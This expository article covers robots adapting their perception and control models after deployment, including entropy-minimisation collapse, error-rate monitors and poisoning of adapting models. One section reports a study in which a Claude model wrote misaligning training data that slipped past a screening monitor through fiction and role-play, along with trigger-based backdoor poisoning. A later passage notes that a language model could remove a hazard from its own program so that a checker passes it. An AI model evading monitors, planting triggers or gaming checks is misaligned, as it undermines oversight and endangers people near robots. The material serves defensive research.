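This update is easy because the robot measures the right answer and has only one number to change. Most learned components have millions of parameters and receive much less information. A robot arm may learn only whether it succeeded. It can add its successful attempts to its training data and imitate them, but a failed attempt doesn't show which action was wrong or what would have worked. A perception model receives even less information, because nobody labels the camera images. *Test-time adaptation* is an attempt to learn from such unlabelled inputs by changing the model's parameters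 while it is in use.

### Minimising entropy

The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, named after "test entropy". Its loss is the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. No label appears in this formula. Wang and colleagues chose it because predictions with lower entropy were more often correct in their tests, and more heavily corrupted images produced higher entropy.

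Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a feature x and computes

x′ = γ(x − m)/s + β,

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, γ is a scale and β is a shift. Tent recalculates m and s from each new batch of images and adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and all the others stay fixed.

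Suppose the warehouse lights are dimmed, and a feature that used to average 10 with a standard deviation of 2 now averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 6 is now above average, but the old layer would convert it to (6 − 10)/2 = −2, far below average. With the recalculated statistics, it becomes (6 − 5)/1 = 1.

The entropy step is riskier. If it acted directly on the logits, a step of size η would change the logit of class k by

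η p_k (log p_k + H).

If the model classifies a person as a pallet with probability 0.9 and as a person with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.325, and the step raises the pallet logit by 0.198η and lowers the person logit by the same amount. With η = 1, the probability of "pallet" rises from 0.90 to 0.93. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so the step makes the model more confident in its mistake. With two classes, the step changes the logits most when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82, and changes them little when the classes are nearly tied or the prediction is already almost certain.

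Tent can still reduce errors because all the images share the same scales and shifts. If the model classifies most of a batch correctly, a change that makes those predictions more confident may also improve the features of the other images and correct some mistakes. With a single image, no other images constrain the update, and the model can lower the entropy just by favouring the class it already ranks highest. Wang and colleagues therefore optimise over whole batches.

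On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the unadapted model had an error rate of 40.8%. Recalculating m and s alone reduced it to 17.3%, and Tent, which also trains the model on its own predictions, reduced it to 14.3%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore came from recalculating m and s. On ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9% with recalculated statistics and 44.0% with Tent. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the model's initial predictions were wrong, though adaptation can sometimes help even when initial accuracy is poor.

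A method without labels also depends on the relation between inputs and correct outputs staying the same, so it may help with a covariate shift such as dim lighting, but not with a concept shift such as the slippery floor.

### Training on the model's own labels

A *pseudo-label* is a prediction that a training algorithm treats as the correct answer. If the model gives "pallet" the highest probability for an image, the algorithm labels the image "pallet" and trains on it. The usual loss raises the logit of a labeled class with probability p by η(1 − p), so the increase is largest for the least confident predictions, which are the most likely to be wrong. It is 0.4η when p is 0.6, about four times the increase from entropy minimization, and 0.1η when p is 0.9, about half the increase from entropy minimization.

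Many methods discard predictions below a confidence threshold for this reason. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, and its error rate on the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs was 15.7%, slightly worse than Tent's. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that uncertain images also cause problems for entropy minimisation, and describes a method, EATA, that leaves them out. Neither filter removes images that the model misclassifies with high confidence, such as a person classified as a pallet.

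Another precaution is to take the labels from a "teacher", a running average of recent versions of the model, so that one bad update has less influence on the next labels. CoTTA, a method from 2022, also averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of each image and restores a random 0.1% of the parameters to their original values at every step.

### Collapse onto a few classes

A model that labels every image a pallet with complete certainty is useless, but it minimises Tent's loss because its predictions have zero entropy. Adaptation can move a model towards this state gradually. If one update makes the model predict "pallet" slightly too often, it will make more confident "pallet" predictions on the next batch, and training on those makes it predict "pallet" even more often.

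*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed how often this happens. It introduced a benchmark, with three levels of difficulty, of ImageNet photographs in which one kind of corruption slowly fades out as another fades in. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the longest comparable benchmark. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of the same network with different methods.

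| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculated statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA minimises entropy but ignores uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. RDumb uses ETA but resets the model to its original parameters every 1,000 batches.

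EATA was the only published method that trained on its own predictions and stayed more accurate than the unadapted model at all three levels. But when Press and colleagues tried a different type of network, a vision transformer, on the medium level, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Recalculating the statistics never caused a collapse in these tests, probably because each batch's statistics are calculated anew, so errors don't carry over.

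Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. It reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, which a camera recording ten frames a second would capture in 21 minutes. At that rate, RDumb's resets, which occur every 64,000 images, would be a little under two hours apart, and the full benchmark would last almost nine days. ETA had looked stable on the older, shorter benchmark, so a robot that adapts well throughout its first day may still fail within the week.

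### Forgetting earlier conditions

The model uses the same scales and shifts for bright days and dim nights. During a long night, adaptation fits them to the night images, and there are no daytime images for checking whether daytime accuracy has dropped. The model may then perform poorly in the morning, although it was accurate the day before.

EATA's penalty is meant to prevent this. It adds a term to the loss,

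λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where θ_i is a parameter, θ_i* is its original value, and F_i is the parameter's *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. Important parameters are therefore expensive to move. This also slows useful adaptation. On the older benchmark, ETA was 2 percentage points more accurate than EATA.

A full reset avoids collapse by erasing everything the model has learned during adaptation. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested the effect of this by showing a network the same four severe corruptions in a cycle, 20 times over. They used ROID, an adaptation method that keeps mixing the original parameters into the updated ones. Without resets, accuracy rose from 35.3% in the first cycle to 38.0% in the last. With resets at fixed intervals, it rose only from 35.6% to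 35.8%, because the model kept relearning what the resets had erased. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) likewise reports a sharp drop in accuracy after each of RDumb's resets. It also found long-run deterioration on drawings and other renditions of objects, so the deterioration isn't limited to artificial noise and blur.

Lim and colleagues reset the model only when its predictions become too concentrated, and they reset only part of it. They average the logits over a batch, convert them into probabilities p̄_k with the softmax function, and compute

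C = Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k.

For average probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, C is −1.08. If predictions shift towards "pallet" and the averages become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, C rises to −0.39. When C exceeds its running average, the method restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores. A penalty like EATA's then pulls important parameters back towards the values they had reached during adaptation.

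In the cycling test, this raised accuracy from 35.7% to 43.0%. On the hard level of the RDumb benchmark, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with selective resets, so even the best version misclassified almost four images in five. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of held-out data from that level, which may explain some of the large gain.

A batch can also contain mostly one class when nothing is wrong, for instance because the robot has spent a minute in front of a row of pallets. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did no harm in their test and that a more sensitive threshold improved accuracy, since a batch with mostly one class is a poor basis for an update anyway.

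### When the system's actions choose its data

The order of the images in these benchmarks doesn't depend on the model's predictions, but a robot's actions affect what it observes next. An update that changes those actions can therefore distort the data used for the next update.

Before the warehouse robot switched to its slow mode, it began to brake 0.34 m from a pallet, slid into it and stopped. If its software records the distance from braking to standstill, it records 0.34 m, exactly as the controller predicted. The software therefore infers a friction value of 0.6, even though the pallet stopped the robot. If every stop ends against a pallet, the friction estimate will never change.

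Suppose instead that half the stops take place in open space, where the robot slides the full 1.02 m, and that after each round of stops it sets its braking distance to the average it recorded. The distance goes from 0.34 m to 0.68 m, then to 0.85 m and 0.94 m. Each round closes half the remaining gap to 1.02 m, and the robot keeps hitting pallets in the meantime. The engineers can avoid this by calculating friction from the speed lost before any contact. Slowing from 2 to 1.63 m/s over 0.34 m gives the correct friction coefficient of 0.2, even if the robot then hits something.

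Cautious behaviour distorts the data in the opposite direction. A robot that brakes gently, at 1 m/s², needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.1, so a successful stop shows only that the coefficient is at least that high. If the contractors later restore the old surface, the robot will keep driving slowly unless it sometimes brakes hard in an empty area.

A policy that learns from its own successes has a similar problem. Suppose a robot arm tries to lift equal numbers of boxes and soft bags, and succeeds with 90% of the boxes and 10% of the bags. Nine-tenths of its new training examples will show boxes. Training on them may make the robot better at lifting boxes but worse at lifting bags. If it also learns to leave bags for human staff, it will collect no further data about them.

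### When to adapt and when to stop

Newer methods have not made adaptation reliably safe. Lim and colleagues tested several, including the 2025 method REM, on a vision transformer and again measured accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| REM | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| ROID, fixed resets | 60.6 | 51.7 | 25.7 |
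| ROID, selective resets | 61.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |

REM was the most accurate method on the easy and medium levels but was less accurate than the unadapted model on the hard one. ROID without resets was also slightly less accurate than the unadapted model there, and both methods' results varied widely from run to run. Adapting may therefore be most dangerous in the conditions where a robot most needs it. On another network, adding a 2025 technique called COME to ROID reduced its accuracy on the easy level from 49.9% to 0.1%.

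The robot also needs a way to detect when adaptation has begun to fail. Press and colleagues found that the parameters grow steadily during entropy minimisation but grow sharply only after accuracy has collapsed, which is too late for a warning.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that estimates a changing model's error rate without new labels. It counts a prediction as uncertain if the model's highest class probability is too low. From labelled images collected before installation, it also knows how often the original model was uncertain but correct. The estimate is then

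error rate ≥ (share uncertain now) − (share uncertain but correct originally).

If 30% of predictions are now uncertain, and 4% of the original predictions were uncertain but correct, at least 26% of the current predictions should be wrong. With an original error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the threshold is 15%, so the alarm goes off, provided there are enough images to rule out chance.

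Tent makes a model more confident whether or not it is right, so a fixed cut-off for calling a prediction uncertain would soon be useless. The monitor therefore runs each new version of the model on 1,000 of the original labelled images and chooses the cut-off that best identifies the model's errors. This lets it detect even a collapsed model that is completely confident, because such a model gets almost all the labelled images wrong, and the best cut-off then counts nearly every prediction as uncertain.

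In tests with heavy noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches for every adaptation method. It stayed silent on unchanged images and on satellite photographs whose gradual change did little harm. When Schirmer and colleagues made Tent collapse by setting its step size far too high, the alarm went off shortly afterwards. They allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is fairly high for a robot that stops work whenever the alarm goes off.

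The monitor's guarantee depends on uncertainty remaining about as informative as it was originally. The guarantee can fail if correct predictions become uncertain much more often, unless enough new confident mistakes offset this. New confident mistakes don't cause false alarms, but they make the estimate too low, so the monitor may miss a real failure.

The alarm also depends on the average error since installation, so it can come considerably late. If the error rate jumped to 90% after 10,000 batches at 10%, the average would take another 667 batches to exceed 15%. With 64 images per batch and ten images a second, that takes 71 minutes. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection has serious consequences. A robot that adapts its perception model should therefore keep an unchanged copy to return to, and should have a laser or other independent means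 of avoiding collisions until the alarm is raised.

### Forged alarms and slow drift

The failures described so far can happen without anyone intending them. But anyone who can change the surroundings a system learns from has some control over its behaviour.

One way to interfere is to deliberately trigger an alarm. The tests described earlier limit how often chance alone triggers one, but they don't protect against someone who causes the data to change. Someone who tampers with a distance sensor or spreads something slippery in one aisle can produce a run of long slides, and the test will correctly detect that the stops have changed. If an alarm automatically starts an update, the attacker also chooses when the robot learns and perhaps what it learns from.

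Engineers can limit the damage by separating the decision to slow the robot from the decision to change its friction value. An alarm can put the robot into its slow mode immediately, because a false alarm would then delay the robot without making it less safe. The friction value can stay the same until there is separate evidence for changing it, such as a measurement that staff take with their own instrument.

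An attacker can also avoid alarms by making small changes. Suppose the robot rejects any update that raises its friction value by more than 5%. An attacker who can bias its measurements could still raise the value from 0.2 to 0.6 in 23 steps, each of which passes the check. The engineers' overall range of 0.1 to 0.6 doesn't help, because 0.6 lies within it. A limit on the total change since the last trusted measurement would stop the drift after a few steps. The engineers could also let the robot lower its friction value by itself but require confirmation to raise it, so that an attacker could make the robot slower but couldn't make it brake too late.

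Accidental drift looks the same at first as drift that someone caused deliberately. A fixed reference set can reveal either kind, but it can't distinguish between them.

### Poisoned inputs

*Poisoning* means planting data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. This used to require access to the training data, but a model that adapts during use trains on whatever its sensors receive.

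Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that a few manipulated inputs can change a model's predictions on other, untouched inputs in the same batch. This can happen through normalisation layers that use the batch's own statistics. Suppose nine ordinary images have feature values that average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth, manipulated image has a value of 25. The batch average becomes 7 and the standard deviation about 6.1. An ordinary image with a value of 6 is then normalised to −0.16 instead of +1. If the model used fixed statistics, the manipulated image would affect only its own prediction.

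Wu and colleagues explored two defences. The first starts from a model trained to resist manipulated images. The second estimates the statistics in a way that a few extreme values can't distort. In the example, the median of the ten values would stay close to 5.

Early attacks assumed that the attacker could read the model's current parameters. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that this overestimates what an attacker can know, because an adapting model keeps changing. It proposes testing attacks with limited or no access to the parameters, and counting every input the attacker sends, including harmless ones, when measuring the effort an attack takes. A defence that works under these conditions is more relevant to a warehouse, where an intruder might put an object in front of a camera but is unlikely to know the network's parameters.

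Later attacks are harder to notice. The older ones lowered accuracy in general or caused errors across a whole class, which a monitor of overall performance has some chance of detecting. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that causes errors only on inputs with a particular marker, called a *trigger*, while other predictions continue to look normal. The attacker never touches the original training data. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm would probably not go off during a successful attack, since a handful of errors on marked objects barely changes the average. Checking the updated model on ordinary labelled images would also miss the problem unless some of them contained the trigger.

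Periodic resets remove whatever the model has learned from poisoned inputs, which limits how long one attack lasts but doesn't stop the attacker from starting again. Lim and colleagues' selective reset may remove less, because it deliberately preserves some of what the model has learned, and they designed it for accidental errors rather than errors introduced by an attacker.

### Harmful data that pass inspection

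Inspecting local data before training on them is an obvious precaution, but two results from late 2026 show that it has weaknesses, mainly for language models.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model from Anthropic to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

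Balcells Obeso and colleagues describe the game as deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would rarely be able to practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. The result shows that a search can find such data, but it does not show that they are common or easy to plant in a production model.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data can be nearly harmless on their own but become effective once someone adds clean data. They told one copy of a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the model without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the second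 copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave the cause ambiguous. Every one of them contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so training can attribute the hidden trait to either. It tends to choose the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the trait and leave the name as the only explanation. In a simplified regression model, the share of the trait that the trigger activates is

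L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)].

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the formula accounts for the pattern but didn't predict the 72%.

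A further experiment is the most relevant to robots because it used a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it to read handwritten digits, then continued training on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Afterwards, the classifier read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the training set also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier read at most 0.3% of the test digits as 7. When the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s was added instead, the figure was 6.2%, so the increase depended on the clean images showing the same digits as the poisoned ones.

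In this case, the poison alone made the classifier label patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time. The additional clean images spread the fault to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

Neither result comes from a physical system. A record of stopping distances contains nothing obviously similar to the fiction and role-play that defeated Anthropic's monitor. Such text could matter for robots whose models also learn from text, such as the vision-language-action models described earlier, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues did not test any.

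Clarke and colleagues' mechanism is more general, since it needs only a trigger, a false association and matching data without the trigger. A company that retrains one model on images from a hundred warehouses could supply all three if someone planted marked, mislabelled images at one site, because the other 99 would provide matching images without the mark. But a network that reads small handwritten digits is far simpler than a robot's perception model. The effect also depended on the training algorithm, and it disappeared in the German experiment when Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent. The attacker would also need to influence the labels, which is easier when staff or automatic outcome records supply them than when the model labels its own images.

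The company should therefore test the model it has trained on the full mixture, because a trial with one site's images may show little. It could also remove features that identify an image's source, such as a site's watermark. Clarke and colleagues suggest this defence but have not tested it. It would not remove a sticker on a pallet, and test images without the sticker would not reveal what the model had learned about it.

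## Building a simulation on site and training a new component in it

Correcting the friction value is enough for the warehouse robot as long as it brakes in a straight line. But suppose a neural network trained for a floor with good grip controls the robot when it brakes and turns at the same time. On the new coating the robot may slide sideways into a shelf, and changing one number won't fix the network, so the robot needs a new turning controller. Engineers often train one by *reinforcement learning*, in which the controller, called a policy, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and is gradually adjusted to increase that reward. The robot crashes often early in training, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulation.

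The manufacturer's simulation still has the old floor, and perhaps a different layout. A robot could build a more suitable one from its own observations. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, call this the *real–sim–real* problem. The robot observes the real environment, builds a simulation, trains in it, acts in the real environment, and corrects the simulation if its predictions differ from the results.

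### From one camera view to many simulations

Thierauf and Scheutz's robot begins with an ordinary planner, which has a list of facts, such as "the food is in the pot", and a list of actions. If some sequence of known actions reaches the goal, the robot carries it out. It builds simulations only if no such sequence exists.

The robot builds the simulations using a *vision-language model*, which answers written questions about images. The robot has 3D models of certain kinds of object, and it asks the vision-language model which of these objects are visible. It then asks where each one is relative to a reference object, allowing only answers from a fixed list, such as "on", "above" or "left of". The resulting layout is rough, because "above" doesn't specify how far above.

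A picture also doesn't always show how an object works. A drawer may slide out or open to the left or right, and its handle may need a twist, a pull or the release of a latch. The robot builds a separate simulation for each combination. Three kinds of opening and three kinds of handle make nine simulations, and a second drawer with the same possibilities raises the number to 81.

The robot picks one simulation at random and trains in it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If training finds a solution, the robot tries it in the real room; otherwise it discards that simulation and picks another. The learning algorithm moves the simulated objects directly instead of controlling a simulated arm. It learns, for example, that the door must open before the food can move, and a conventional motion planner then computes how the real arm can open the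 door. A rough layout is therefore good enough, but the method produces a new step for a plan and could not produce the warehouse robot's turning controller.

After each real action, the robot removes every simulation that predicted a different outcome. For example, if twisting a handle fails, it removes all the simulations in which twisting works.

The same logic would work on the warehouse floor. Suppose the robot has six simulations, with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. For a hard stop from 1.15 m/s, they predict stopping distances from 0.67 m at the lowest friction to 0.11 m at the highest, so a measured distance of 0.34 m would match only the simulation with a coefficient of 0.2. As before, a gentle stop would narrow the choice much less.

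The published rule removes a simulation unless its prediction equals the observation. A measured distance of 0.35 m would remove all six simulated floors, so a robot that works with continuous measurements needs a tolerance. Even in a kitchen, a gripper that slips off a handle could cause the robot to discard the correct simulation. It is also risky to discard a simulation because training finds no solution in it. The goal may really be out of reach, or training may have failed, and either way the robot moves on to a simulation that is more optimistic but not necessarily more accurate.

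### The toy kitchen

Thierauf and Scheutz demonstrated the method with a seven-jointed arm and an IKEA toy kitchen. The arm had to take a plush food item from the top cabinet and put it in a pot, but its planner had no action for opening the cabinet, so the robot learned one in simulation. The arm first tried to turn the handle, and the effort measured at its wrist showed that this had failed. The robot discarded the corresponding simulation, chose one in which the handle only needed a pull, and opened the door. The ordinary planner could then finish the task.

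The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it gives little evidence of how often they would. Thierauf and Scheutz ran only one scenario, and they forced the first guess to be wrong so that the robot would have something to correct. They also told the robot where the food was, because the camera couldn't see into the closed cabinet. Every object had to be a combination of types the robot already had models for, so it would have failed on a door with an unfamiliar mechanism.

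They also did not repeat the test with different random seeds, arguing that the system is deterministic. This is a weak reason because their method picks simulations at random and reinforcement learning results usually vary from run to run.

### Rebuilding the places where a robot had trouble

A robot that has already worked somewhere can build a simulation from its record of what happened there. *Learning Real-world Autonomous Navigation by Self-Supervised Environment Synthesis* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes such a method for wheeled robots. The robot drives with its existing policy and records its position, its sensor readings and how often it has to reverse. The method then cuts each trip into 5-metre stretches and reconstructs each stretch as a small map of 30 by 30 cells, each either free or occupied.

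Most stretches are easy and teach the policy little. Xu and colleagues collected 16,528 maps from 5,000 trips through 50 houses and kept the 3,769 with more than 50 reversing commands. That was still too many for training, so they tried three ways of reducing them to 100: training a generative network to produce new maps that resembled the difficult ones, grouping similar maps and taking some from each group, and picking maps at random. They then continued training the existing policy, which adjusts the settings of a conventional motion planner, and tested it in five other houses.

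| Policy | Success rate | Average time of successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 36.3 s |
| Retrained on random difficult maps | 71.0% | 35.9 s |
| Retrained on maps chosen from groups | 80.6% | 32.2 s |
| Retrained on invented maps | 85.0% | 27.2 s |
| Trained from scratch on invented maps | 74.3% | 30.4 s |
| Conventional planner, default settings | 75.5% | 43.8 s |

Local data alone were not enough, since training on random difficult maps brought no improvement. The retrained policy also depended on what it had learned before, because training from scratch on the same invented maps gave a much worse result.

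Xu and colleagues simulated all these houses in place of a large real deployment. They also tested a physical robot in one building, where it identified two difficult places. After the robot trained on copies of them, its average time fell from 18.5 to 11.3 seconds in one and from 38.4 to 15.6 seconds in the other. Those tests used the same two places as the training, so they provide no evidence about the robot's performance in the rest of the building. A grid of free and occupied cells also can't represent a slippery floor.

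### A robot's simulation of its own body

Sometimes the robot has changed rather than the building. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) describes a robot arm that learned a model of its own shape and movement from an ordinary camera, without being given a technical drawing or the equations of its motion. As the arm moved through its range, the camera took 12,000 small images, each paired with the angles of the four joints.

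The model consists of three neural networks. One processes the coordinates of a point in space, another processes joint angles, and the third combines the results to estimate whether the arm occupies that point (σ) and whether the camera could see it there (α). To predict a pixel, the model adds up the products along the corresponding line of sight,

pixel = Σ_k σ_k α_k,

using 64 points on each line. Training compares the predicted silhouette with the one in the camera image. The arm can then use the model to find joint angles that put its tip at a chosen position. It followed a spiral in this way, and also avoided obstacles whose positions Hu and colleagues had supplied.

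To imitate damage, the researchers replaced one part of the arm with a bent one. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera images, which revealed the fault. The researchers then continued training the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm, and its predictions came closer to matching the camera images again. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, Lipson argues that such a simulation can keep changing as the robot wears or is damaged.

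The test conditions were favourable, with a painted arm against a plain background. The researchers measured accuracy only in flat images because they had no direct measurement of the arm's 3D shape. A later self-model, in *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025), was less accurate when the joints moved through a larger range. Hu and colleagues' model also does not model forces, so it can represent a bent arm but not a worn tyre's loss of grip.

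### From a video to a working policy

The newest systems take a video of a workspace and produce a policy that runs on a real robot there. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a table and its surroundings as a *digital twin*, a term that usually means a simulation updated with measurements to match a particular machine and its surroundings. A language model translates an instruction such as "put the blue block into the red bowl" into goals and success tests, choosing only from ones the researchers have programmed. A planner then solves the task in the simulation with the objects in many positions, and the solutions become training examples for a vision-language-action model.

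For the block task, DREAM needed 36 minutes to produce its first example and a few seconds for each one after that. The better of two models then succeeded in 93.3% of real trials after training on 1,000 generated examples, compared with 86.7% after training on 100 that a person had recorded by remote control. This is a difference of one trial out of 15, so a one-minute video could replace the operator's work with about the same outcome. On a longer task with two pieces of fruit, however, the other model succeeded once in 15 trials with generated examples and four times with human ones. DREAM assumes that nothing else in the scene moves and that all objects are rigid.

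In *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents do more of the work. One agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, builds the simulation from a video, and another, using GPT-6 Astra, writes and revises a program that controls the robot. All 18 reconstructed scenes passed a visual check. The second agent solved 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those solutions also worked on the real robot.

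The visual check compares colours and depths. Its reference depths come from the same video, and it allows an average depth error of up to 15 cm. An agent also decides which objects can move, and Li and colleagues describe these decisions as hypotheses, not measurements. Further tests check whether simulated objects settle and can be grasped. A simulated warehouse with the old friction value could easily pass the visual check, because the new floor looks almost the same as the old one.

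### A program as a model of the environment

A simulation can also be a short program that states the rules of the environment. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect such a program, replay it exactly and check it separately from the language model that wrote it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that robots use this approach when they enter an unfamiliar environment. The paper comes from a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments.

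The proposed cycle has five steps:

1. A language model writes a specification, meaning a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do, from human instructions or the robot's first observations.
2. It writes a program that describes how the environment behaves, in a language such as PRISM, which can express probabilities.
3. A *model checker*, a tool that analyses the possible behaviour of such a program mathematically, tests it against the specification and can return a counterexample.
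4. The language model uses the counterexample to revise the program or divide the task differently, and the robot derives a policy from the result.
5. The robot carries out part of the task, collects new observations and starts again.

Suppose the specification allows a collision on at most 0.1% of trips. In the program, a forklift crosses a certain aisle on one trip in ten, and the robot fails to stop in time for one in 20 of those crossings. The chance of a collision is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5% per trip, which is too high. The counterexample is the sequence in which the robot enters the aisle, the forklift crosses and the robot slides into it. The language model could then generate a plan to drive more slowly in that aisle.

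The language model could also remove the forklift from the program. The model checker would then calculate a collision probability of zero and accept the program, because it compares the program with the specification, not with the warehouse. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model during training when its programs pass. This could encourage such revisions unless the reward also depended on how well the programs predicted real observations. Delgrange acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent, that checking may be slow, and that mistakes in the model or specification can grow as the cycle repeats.

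Parts of the cycle already work. *Schema*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), has a language model write a program that predicts what will happen next in an unfamiliar game. It tests each version of the program on everything observed so far, uses the program to plan, and stops carrying out a plan as soon as a prediction is wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover, this raised the score of Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% to 99.2%. The score measures how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players.

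Stopping at the first wrong prediction was especially valuable. When Zeng and colleagues removed this feature in tests with an older model on the ten hardest games, the score fell from 72.9% to 52.4%. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. Without the feature, it continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

There is also evidence that counterexamples help language models write programs. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) reports that a system with a checker needed one-seventh as many attempts as the best earlier method. Those programs guided a search for plans rather than describing an environment. Schema's programs describe an environment, but Schema tests them against past observations, not against a safety specification. Schema's games also follow exact rules, and an agent that loses can try again.

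### How mistakes enter a simulation

Many different simulations can usually fit the same few observations. The warehouse robot stopped in 0.34 m from 1.15 m/s, which is consistent with a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2. It is equally consistent with a floor with a coefficient of 0.15 that rises by 5 cm per metre in the direction of travel, because the slope helps the robot to stop. On the way back, the robot travels downhill and needs 0.67 m to stop. A controller trained for the level floor would allow only half that distance for braking.

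A fitted value may also compensate for a fault in the simulator. The position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) warns that values fitted in one simulator may not carry over to another, because simulators calculate motion and contact differently. A friction coefficient that makes the simulated robot stop as the real one does may therefore not match the actual friction of the floor.

Training then makes the remaining errors worse, because it favours policies that score higher in the simulator than they would in reality. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the errors in their simulator scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10,000 policies, the figure is about 3.9. Reinforcement learning searches far more policies than that, although their errors are not fully independent, because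 similar policies tend to have similar errors.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained neural networks to simulate a four-legged robot from 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. Policies trained in three of these simulators earned higher rewards there than a policy trained in the simulator that the robot's original researchers had released. When Singh tested the policies in a separate physics simulation, those from the three learned simulators fell in all 80 trials, while the policy from the released simulator fell in 10%.

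The rebuilt simulators had almost never predicted a fall because their training data contained only perfect walking, and the policies had moved into situations far from anything in that data. The warehouse robot would have the same problem if it built its simulation only from successful deliveries.

More local data did not reliably make the simulator better for training. Singh also further trained 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics simulation used for testing. All 18 got better at predicting the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk acceptably. Engineers who update a simulator with data from a site could therefore see its predictions improve while it becomes less useful for training. Running a trusted walking policy inside each copy ranked the copies much better than short-range accuracy did, though this test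 may partly have measured how far each copy had moved from the original. Singh tested one robot with one gait, entirely in simulation and on a small computing budget, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

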